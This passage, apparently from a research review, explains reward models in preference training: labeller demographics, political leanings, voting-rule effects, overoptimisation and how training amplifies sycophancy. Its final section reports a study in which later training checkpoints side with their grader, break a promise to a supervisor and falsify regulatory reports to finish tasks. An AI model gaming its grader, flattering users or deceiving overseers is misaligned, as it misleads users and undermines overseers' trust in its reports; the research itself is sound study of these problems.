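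In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, fine-tuning on the same data also moved Llama and Qwen models in the same direction on immigration.

These findings are compatible with a lasting effect of the base model. Studies that follow one model through training measure how much it changes, while Christian and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues measured how different two models remain after the same training. Training can change both models a lot and still leave them different. The base model may therefore matter little compared with a change of fine-tuning data, but may still lead to differences between two assistants fine-tuned on identical data.

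### When the policy and the reward share a base

Developers also have a practical reason to build the reward model and the policy from the same language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper behind the leaderboard of that name, reports that PPO worked much less well when the reward model and the policy came from different starting points. In those cases, some of the leaderboard's best reward models often failed to improve the policy at all.

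If the reward model and the starting policy come from the same base model, they may share its leanings, and training would compound those leanings. In a made-up example, the starting policy gives an answer about freedom twice as often as one about love, and the reward model scores the freedom answer 0.5 points higher. At β = 0.5, training raises the odds of the freedom answer from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. If a reward model from another family scored the love answer 0.5 points higher, the odds would instead fall to about 0.7:1. This effect follows from the formula for the best policy, but no experiment has measured it for agency and communion.

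The same concern applies to language models that act as judges, especially at DeepSeek, where the policy judges its own answers. Preference data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, so a judge that is trained on little of it may keep more of its original leanings, unless the written criteria counteract them.

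## Whose preferences does the score represent, and are they values?

A reward model gets part of its leaning from its base model and most of the rest from preference data. The score therefore depends on who made the choices in that data, what instructions they had, and how training combined the choices of people who disagreed.

### Who labels, and under what instructions

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, and kept those who did well on a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues describe training them for the project, writing detailed instructions for each task and answering their questions in a shared chat room. This supervision presumably made the labels more consistent and closer to the researchers' own idea of a good answer. For an earlier project on summaries, OpenAI surveyed its labellers and found a range of nationalities, ages and backgrounds, but they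 were more likely to be White and American. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) adds that on tasks where people might disagree, the labellers should include members of the groups that the model will affect.

Public datasets vary widely in how many people they draw on. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with HH-RLHF and PRISM.

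| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People who made them | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Data separates one person's choices from another's | no | yes | yes |

Nobody can use HH-RLHF to study how its 115 labellers differed, because it doesn't record who made which choice.

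The instructions labellers receive matter as much as who the labellers are. A labeller who marks one answer as more helpful may personally prefer the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such labels "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, which assess how well something meets a particular standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. On this reading, the score represents the developer's standard as a fairly small group of contractors understood it.

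### Reading opinions off a reward model

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used opinion polls to find out whose views seven open reward models came closest to. The main source was a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, with the answers of 60 social groups. Elle gave each reward model a question with its list of choices, scored every choice as the answer, and converted the scores into shares:

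share of choice c = exp(r(q, c)) / (sum of exp(r(q, c′)) over all choices c′)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. At β = 1, the best policy would give the answers in the same proportions if it started out equally likely to give each one.

Elle then compared these shares with the percentage of each group that picked each choice. The choices have an order, such as from "very good" to "very bad", so the comparison used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how many steps, to match the other. With N choices, the agreement on a question is

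1 − distance / (N − 1)

The measure is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they are at opposite ends of the scale. Elle averaged it over all the questions.

The level of agreement depended mainly on the reward model. On questions from PRISM, where Elle used a different distance measure, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for a model built on Pythia 7B. Reward models differ in the scale of their scores, which may explain some of this gap without any difference in opinions. For example, doubling every score makes the shares more lopsided but leaves the ranking of the choices unchanged.

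The order of the groups was more consistent across reward models. On the Pew questions, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and supporters of a party other than the main ones also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The correlation was 0.91 for the order of income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups.

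This ranking may only reflect how evenly each group's opinions are divided. A reward model with no opinions, which gave every choice the same score, would come closest to groups whose members are evenly divided and furthest from groups with strong shared views, such as people at the political extremes. So the ranking doesn't show that these reward models express the outlook of poorer Southerners.

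Elle also tested for stereotypes, and the results depended heavily on the model and the test. In one test, a text might say that a Christian and a Muslim both fled from a bombing and that the Christian confessed. The reward model then scores three answers to the question of who planted the bomb: the Muslim, the Christian, or unknown. Beaver never gave its top score to "unknown". When the text showed that the stereotype was wrong, Beaver still scored the stereotyped answer above the correct one about 60% of the time. Another model, UltraRM, did well on this test, but on a second one it consistently scored stereotyped sentences above sentences that contradicted the stereotype. These preferences for stereotypes fit the low scores that other reward models gave to words for minorities.

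Developers could easily correct a poor match if a reward model followed instructions about whom to represent. Elle tried adding three things to the prompt: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question with the group's answer. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without these additions. On stereotypes, the additions made two models worse and one better. Preference data rarely records who the labeller was, so a reward model has little chance to learn how such a description should change its scores. Elle tested these models in 2024, and judge models that read written criteria may respond better.

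### A political leaning and a dispute about it

Earlier research had found that pretrained language models tended to lean right and moved left after fine-tuning. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models might contribute to this shift. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

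More surprisingly, reward models trained without human preference data can also favor left-leaning statements. Fulay and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets that covered Wikipedia facts, science, everyday facts, and questions that tend to draw false answers. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the trained model scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and the gap usually grew with model size.

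Political content in the facts probably doesn't explain the leaning, because it made up only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found before training. They also trained a simple model that uses only sequences of three words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared a style. Style could explain the leaning that came from the everyday facts, but not most of the rest. The cause remains unknown, though one possibility is that the models learned in pretraining which topics are politically charged.

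More recent work suggests that tests of political leaning partly measure sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of 1,540 survey questions. When the prompt presented the person asking as a conservative Republican, the answers moved right, and the models that had leaned furthest left moved the most. Some of the usual leaning may therefore come from tailoring answers to the sort of person likely to give a political questionnaire. This can't directly explain the results of Fulay and colleagues, because their statements had no asker. But a reward model that overrates agreement could train a policy to adapt its answers in this way.

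Researchers who find a left-leaning bias typically describe it as a problem, and some developers have tried to remove it. Meta has said that all the leading language models have historically leaned left and that it wants to remove bias from its own. xAI presents its model Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. Some evidence suggests that users also want less slanted answers. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a study in which people perceived a left slant in various models' answers and preferred more neutral ones.

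Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the leaning follows from developers' stated aims of making models harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. This draws on concerns about harm and fairness, which are central to progressive morality. Conservatives also care about loyalty, authority and sanctity, which don't appear in developers' guidelines. As for honesty, the evidence on climate change and vaccines contradicts claims that are more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, so criticising the leaning means arguing against alignment itself.

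Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues in support of the point about honesty, but the study's results by topic don't fit it well. In the reward models trained on truth, the left leaning was strongest on labour unions and unremarkable on climate change. Right-leaning statements scored higher than left-leaning ones on the death penalty and slightly higher on taxes. Evidence can't settle whether unions deserve support in the way it can settle whether the climate is warming.

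The point about harmlessness depends on which harms a developer counts. People on both sides of the abortion debate believe they are preventing harm, and Hagendorff accepts that the current focus on harm and fairness may be relatively narrow. In the experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, the political weights and the helpfulness weights had largely independent effects. So a left leaning seems to come from many separate choices rather than being an unavoidable result of making a model safe. Some of these choices are easy to defend, such as following the evidence on vaccines, but it's hard to see why a reward model should favour one side on labour unions.

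### What one score does to disagreement

A score can misrepresent people even if every label is honest and the labellers are a perfect sample of the public. Suppose answer A is worth 1 and answer B is worth 0 to 60% of people, while A is worth 0 and B is worth 5 to the other 40%. B's average worth is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

If everyone chooses the answer that is worth more to them, 60% choose A. The loss is smallest when the predicted share matches the actual one:

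σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405

The fitted score is therefore higher for A. After training with β = 0.1, a policy that starts from equal odds gives A about 98% of the time, and the average worth of its answers falls from 1.3 to about 0.62.

This result assumes that people always choose the answer worth more to them. If each person instead followed the Bradley–Terry model, with worth in place of the score, the first group would choose A only 73% of the time, because its preference is weak, and the second group would almost always choose B. A would get 44% of all the choices, so B would get the higher score. Strong preferences can therefore affect a reward model by making people's choices more consistent, but there is no guarantee that people's choices vary in the way this model assumes.

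Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

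With only two answers, the fitted score follows the majority. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it follows a voting rule called the Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear. The reward model then ranks answers by

Borda count of A = average of P(a person chooses A over B), taken over all the other answers B

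Ranking answers by Borda count can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40% of the choices against A and all of them against C, which average to a Borda count of 0.7. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people like A best. Without C in the data, A would have come first. The ranking of two answers can thus depend on what else the developer asked people to compare.

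The rule also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Paid labellers may have no reason to do this, but organised users who rate a chatbot's answers on a political subject might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average worth from comparisons alone, however many there are. A comparison records which answer a person chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. The fitted ranking does match average worth if the hidden differences between people vary in the same way for every answer. That may be roughly true of careless mistakes, but not of the Pell Grant example. Average worth isn't obviously the right goal either, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences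 could be dangerous.

### How much people differ, and how little the answers do

Zhang and colleagues measured how much people disagree about ordinary chatbot answers. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced.

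The analysis used two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones. The other contrasts self-expression values with survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security. In every country, people were most often near the middle, but substantial numbers fell clearly on each side of both dimensions.

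The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, all of them gave answers almost entirely on the secular and self-expression sides, and their range covered the preferences of only 41% of people. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The comparison with people is imperfect. People chose among prepared answers, which the researchers had designed to bring out differences in values, while the models wrote their own. Another language model, GPT-4o, then judged which values the models' answers expressed.

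This uniformity also affects the preference data, because the answers that people compare usually come from language models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if all four replies are secular, people's choices among them can't show this difference.

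In a further experiment, the researchers took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label the answers as if it always preferred one particular value. They then trained Llama models on these labels with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. Training on the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 different models, barely moved the Llama models towards the chosen value. The labels were highly consistent, but the answers didn't differ enough. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on these answers beat their original versions in about 70–90% of comparisons, according to the same judge. So recruiting a more varied group of labellers is not enough if they all have to choose between similar answers.

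### Choices and values

Even a perfectly representative reward model would learn from choices, which may reflect haste, flattery or taste more than values. Collecting more data doesn't help if people share the same weakness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that even with unlimited data and capacity, a reward model would favour agreement if raters favoured answers that affirm the user's position. Such a model may be an accurate record of what people chose, whereas a bonus for agreement in a program that checks answers against known facts would mean that somebody had specified the reward badly.

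People's short-term and long-term wants can also differ. Someone who shares a first novel may want praise tonight but also hope to become a better writer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist at several levels and that people partly form them through interaction, so preferences recorded at one moment can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. A developer who measures success only by whether preferences are satisfied can't tell a system that respects people from one that changes what they want.

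Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad uses. When people plan a trip or buy groceries, they usually know how to weigh time against comfort or quality against cost, so one score can represent the trade-off reasonably well. But a general assistant works across many situations, and a judgement about one kind of answer may not apply to another. They propose that developers aim for the standards of a good assistant instead of users' preferences. Such an assistant would admit when it is unsure what the user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, avoid manipulation, and take other people's interests into account.

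On this view, preference data is still useful evidence about values, and some choices are better evidence than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, which would be a large change from current practice.

Any alternative also needs someone's judgement. Somebody has to say what a good assistant does, and people who disagree about abortion will probably also disagree about how an assistant should discuss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such standards are contested and want the people affected to negotiate them, with different standards for different kinds of AI system. Where no real agreement exists, developers could use the standards that people would hypothetically agree on. But someone has to work out what those standards are, and a company could easily conclude that everyone would have agreed to the ones it already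 prefers.

Their best answer is that adding up preferences also requires someone to decide how much each person's preferences count, and that people can agree more easily on a limited set of rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome. The reply is right that this still requires judgement. But a written standard makes the judgement easier to dispute than an average of 115 strangers' choices does, because people can object to a particular line in it.

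### Separate scores, distributions and voting rules

Several remedies keep preference data but change how developers combine it. The table applies some of them to the example where 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B.

| Method | Answer people get | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| One score, β = 0.1 | A 98% of the time | 0.62 |
| One score, β = 1 | A 60% of the time | 1.16 |
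| Choose the highest average worth | always B | 2.0 |
| Choose the answer with the weakest objection | always B | 2.0 |
| A separate score for each group | each group's favourite | 2.6 |

Separate scores do best here because nobody has to compromise. They require data that shows who made each choice, with enough choices from each person to learn from. Community Alignment was designed partly for this. It includes 2,582 prompts that were each judged by at least ten people, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within every country, so broad groups are a crude guide to what each person prefers. Separate scores also don't help when one answer affects other people. Most users of an image generator might be happy for it to copy an artist's work even though the artist would object. An assistant that gives conservatives conservative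 answers and liberals liberal ones may also satisfy everyone just by telling them what they want to hear.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, s, for each answer. The predicted chance that a person chooses A over B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A wide distribution is a warning that people, or their instructions, disagree about an answer.

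The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time when the researchers used its average score, but 13% when they used a score near the bottom of each distribution. With that lower score, its accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

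The low score works because a harmful but helpful answer does well by one standard and very badly by the other. But the experiment covered two sets of instructions, not two groups of people with different values. On politics or religion, the same caution would penalise any answer that divides people and could leave an assistant with very little to say. The researchers also measured only the scores and did not train a policy on them.

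A third approach is to choose the voting rule deliberately, since fitting one score already amounts to using a particular rule, the Borda count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss giving some people a veto, such as copyright holders when a model might copy their work. They also suggest giving priority to the people an answer could harm most, who often know more about the harm, or giving all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. In the 60–40 example, the strongest objection to A is worth 5 and the strongest to B is worth 1, so B wins.

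To apply that last rule, developers would have to ask people how strongly they feel. Ratings can show this, but the same person can rate the same exchange very differently on different occasions. Once people know that stronger objections count for more, they also have a reason to exaggerate.

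## What happens when a model is trained hard against the score?

A better sample of labellers or a fairer voting rule changes what the score represents, but any score learned from data contains errors, and training favours the answers that the score overrates. Overoptimisation is training so far that the score keeps rising but the answers stop improving.

### How a mostly accurate score misleads

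Suppose that a score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The score is right on average, but the answers at the top of the ranking are there partly because they are good and partly because the error happened to favour them. If quality and error both follow bell curves, then

expected quality above average = (score above average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

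When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average.

Error of this kind makes the gains smaller than the score suggests but doesn't reverse them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes actual declines in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues add that very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating one, can get the same score, and that training tends to find whichever is easier to produce.

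Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a prompt has three possible answers. The score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, and answer C has a lot of that feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

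This reward model would look excellent on a test. Given two different answers drawn from the starting model, it scores the better one higher about 92% of the time. Its only mistakes involve C, which is rare. The next table uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to show what happens as β falls.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average score | Average quality |
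|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | below 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.00625 | 0.50 | below 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The average score rises all the way down the table. Average quality peaks at about 0.86, when β is near 0.035, and drops below its starting level when β is less than about 0.008. At β = 0.05, A's lead of 0.14 over B multiplies the odds of A over B by about 16, while C's lead of 0.02 over A multiplies the odds of C over A by only 1.5. Light training therefore mostly removes B, which is an improvement. At β = 0.00625, C's lead over A multiplies the odds by about 25, which is enough to make up for C's rarity.

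Gans also proves that training improves average quality at any β if the score equals true quality, so the decline comes entirely from the error in the score. Gans recommends leaving the language model broadly capable and using a score afterwards to choose among its answers, so that developers could change their priorities without retraining. But choosing the highest-scoring answer also maximises the score, and it can go wrong in the same way.

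### Measuring the turning point

Gao and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, ran the founding experiment on this. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken many human judgements, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

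They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers measured how far each optimised policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

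best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The starting policy's gold score is set to zero. The constant a reflects the initial gain, b reflects how quickly that gain erodes, and both differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
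| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain has gone | a / b | e^(a/b) |

With best-of-n, the policy loses everything it gained by the time it is twice as far from its starting point as it was at the peak. With reinforcement learning, this happens at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

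The distance a policy moves is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves it much further for the same gain. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of *a* fitted every reward model, while *b* fell steadily as the models grew. A smaller *b* makes the peak higher and puts it further out. With best-of-n, halving *b* while keeping *a* fixed would double both the distance to the peak and its height.

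More data also helped, though the researchers found no equally simple formula for its effect. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The researchers also found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data.

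A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less from training, but it did not overoptimise sooner. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's.

The KL penalty worked like early stopping. At any distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score. Raising β would therefore only move the policy to an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

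Their formula also suggests a remedy, which is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Suppose a developer does this k times and the policy moves a distance d/k each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which must fail for large k because their formula does not hold at short distances.

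### The gold model is also a stand-in

One of the paper's examples shows the limits of a gold model. The policy had to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a 12-million-parameter proxy picked as n grew.

| n | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
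| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The experiment can detect errors like the proxy's preference for a tornado. But the gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge, so the experiment counted the move from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they measured the gap between a proxy and its labels but could not measure the gap between the labels and what people want. The gold model and the proxies also share the GPT-3 architecture, and a fault common to both would never lower the gold score. If people had judged the answers, measured quality might well have peaked earlier.

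Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of the answers as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic curve in d fitted these results with about the same error. Correcting the training objective for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

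There seems to have been little direct follow-up in 2025 and 2026. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) returns to the question of data, noting that the 2022 experiment varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge delays the peak, as a larger reward model does. But whether the stronger judge improved the answers at all depended on whether they were assessed by doctors' criteria or by a panel that didn't see the rubric. The choice of gold standard can therefore determine whether overoptimisation appears in the results.

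### How sycophancy grows

The mathematics of overoptimisation, which concerns quality as a whole, also applies to a single trait. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (February 2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use it to explain why assistants often agree with users more after preference training than before.

Take prompts in which the user has expressed a false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, let r be the answer's score, and write E for an average over the starting model's answers to one prompt. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so its rate of agreement is

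E[g · e^(r/β)] / E[e^(r/β)]

Under light optimisation, β is large and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Substituting this gives

(E[g] + E[g · r]/β) / (1 + E[r]/β) ≈ E[g] + (E[g · r] − E[g] · E[r]) / β

The difference in brackets is the covariance of g and r under the starting model, so

change in agreement ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

This is a special case of the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues used. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance has a simple form. If the starting model agrees with probability p,

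Cov(g, r) = p · (1 − p) · (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and answers that agree score 0.5 points higher on average. At β = 2, training raises that rate by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 2, or about 5 percentage points. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. Good factual knowledge in the starting model therefore protects it, as long as the optimisation is light.

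Under harder optimisation, average scores no longer determine whether training increases or reduces agreement, because a few very high scores can outweigh them. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so light training increases agreement. Once β falls below about 0.45, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and training reduces agreement. The opposite can also happen, as with answer C in Gans's example. A test at one strength of optimisation may therefore give the wrong idea of what a stronger run would do.

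### Why agreeing answers score higher

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people, and the preference models trained on their choices, sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. Shapira and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues' finding that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

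This bias is better measured by the average log-odds of labellers choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one than by the share of comparisons that agreeing answers win, because under the Bradley–Terry model the average log-odds equal the score gap. Suppose a correcting answer is compared equally often with ten agreeing answers. Nine of them each win 60% of the time, and the last is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of all the comparisons, but their average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model gives them a lower average score than the correcting answer. A mild preference for agreement can therefore be harmless if labellers firmly reject the worst agreeing answers.

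Shapira and colleagues suggest two causes of the bias. A labeller may find the agreeable answer kinder, or may hold the same false belief as the user. If the second cause matters, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent labellers would, though this is still a conjecture.

The researchers took factual questions, mostly from the TruthfulQA and TriviaQA benchmarks, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first reply with "Are you sure?" A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, half when told to support the user and half when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score.

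The researchers next tested whether this gap predicted the effect of optimisation. A different language model answered the prompts, and a reward model picked the best of N answers. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. The researchers also found that a public model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

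These results fit the theory well, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The instructions that produced agreeing answers may also have made them warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. A few prompts have no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also small or old by current standards. Still, correcting answers scored higher than agreeing ones on most prompts, so optimising a score doesn't necessarily make a model agree more.

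The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = β · log(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers / average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers)

If training already reduces agreement, the penalty is zero. Otherwise the penalty returns the rate of agreement to exactly what it was before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one produced with this penalty stays closest to the uncorrected policy. When all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, the penalty is the difference between the two scores.

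The paper does not train a model with the sycophancy penalty, but it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. To use the penalty, developers would need a reliable detector of agreement and a way to recognise false beliefs. A policy could learn to exploit the detector. The penalty also does not reduce any sycophancy the starting model already had.

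### Learning to seek the grader's approval

Gao and colleagues cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. After enough reinforcement learning, a model might learn to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards, and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

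The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as training manuals and meeting transcripts, from an imaginary world in which OpenAI's code grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then compared how often the two copies used a style, for instance double quotation marks:

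gap = (rate when the grader prefers double and users single) − (rate when the grader prefers single and users double)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. But the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and this version had learned its new role least well.

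The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint on documents and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law, later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little during the run. Even if later checkpoints absorb documents better in general, that would not explain why the change was mostly confined to the grader. The trend was clear on short programming problems and mixed on some other tasks.

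The researchers then tested a conflict over honesty. In some documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In others, these roles were reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
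|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could complete its task only by falsifying regulatory reports. In some cases, the late checkpoint mentioned both parties' wishes in its written reasoning and chose the grader's.

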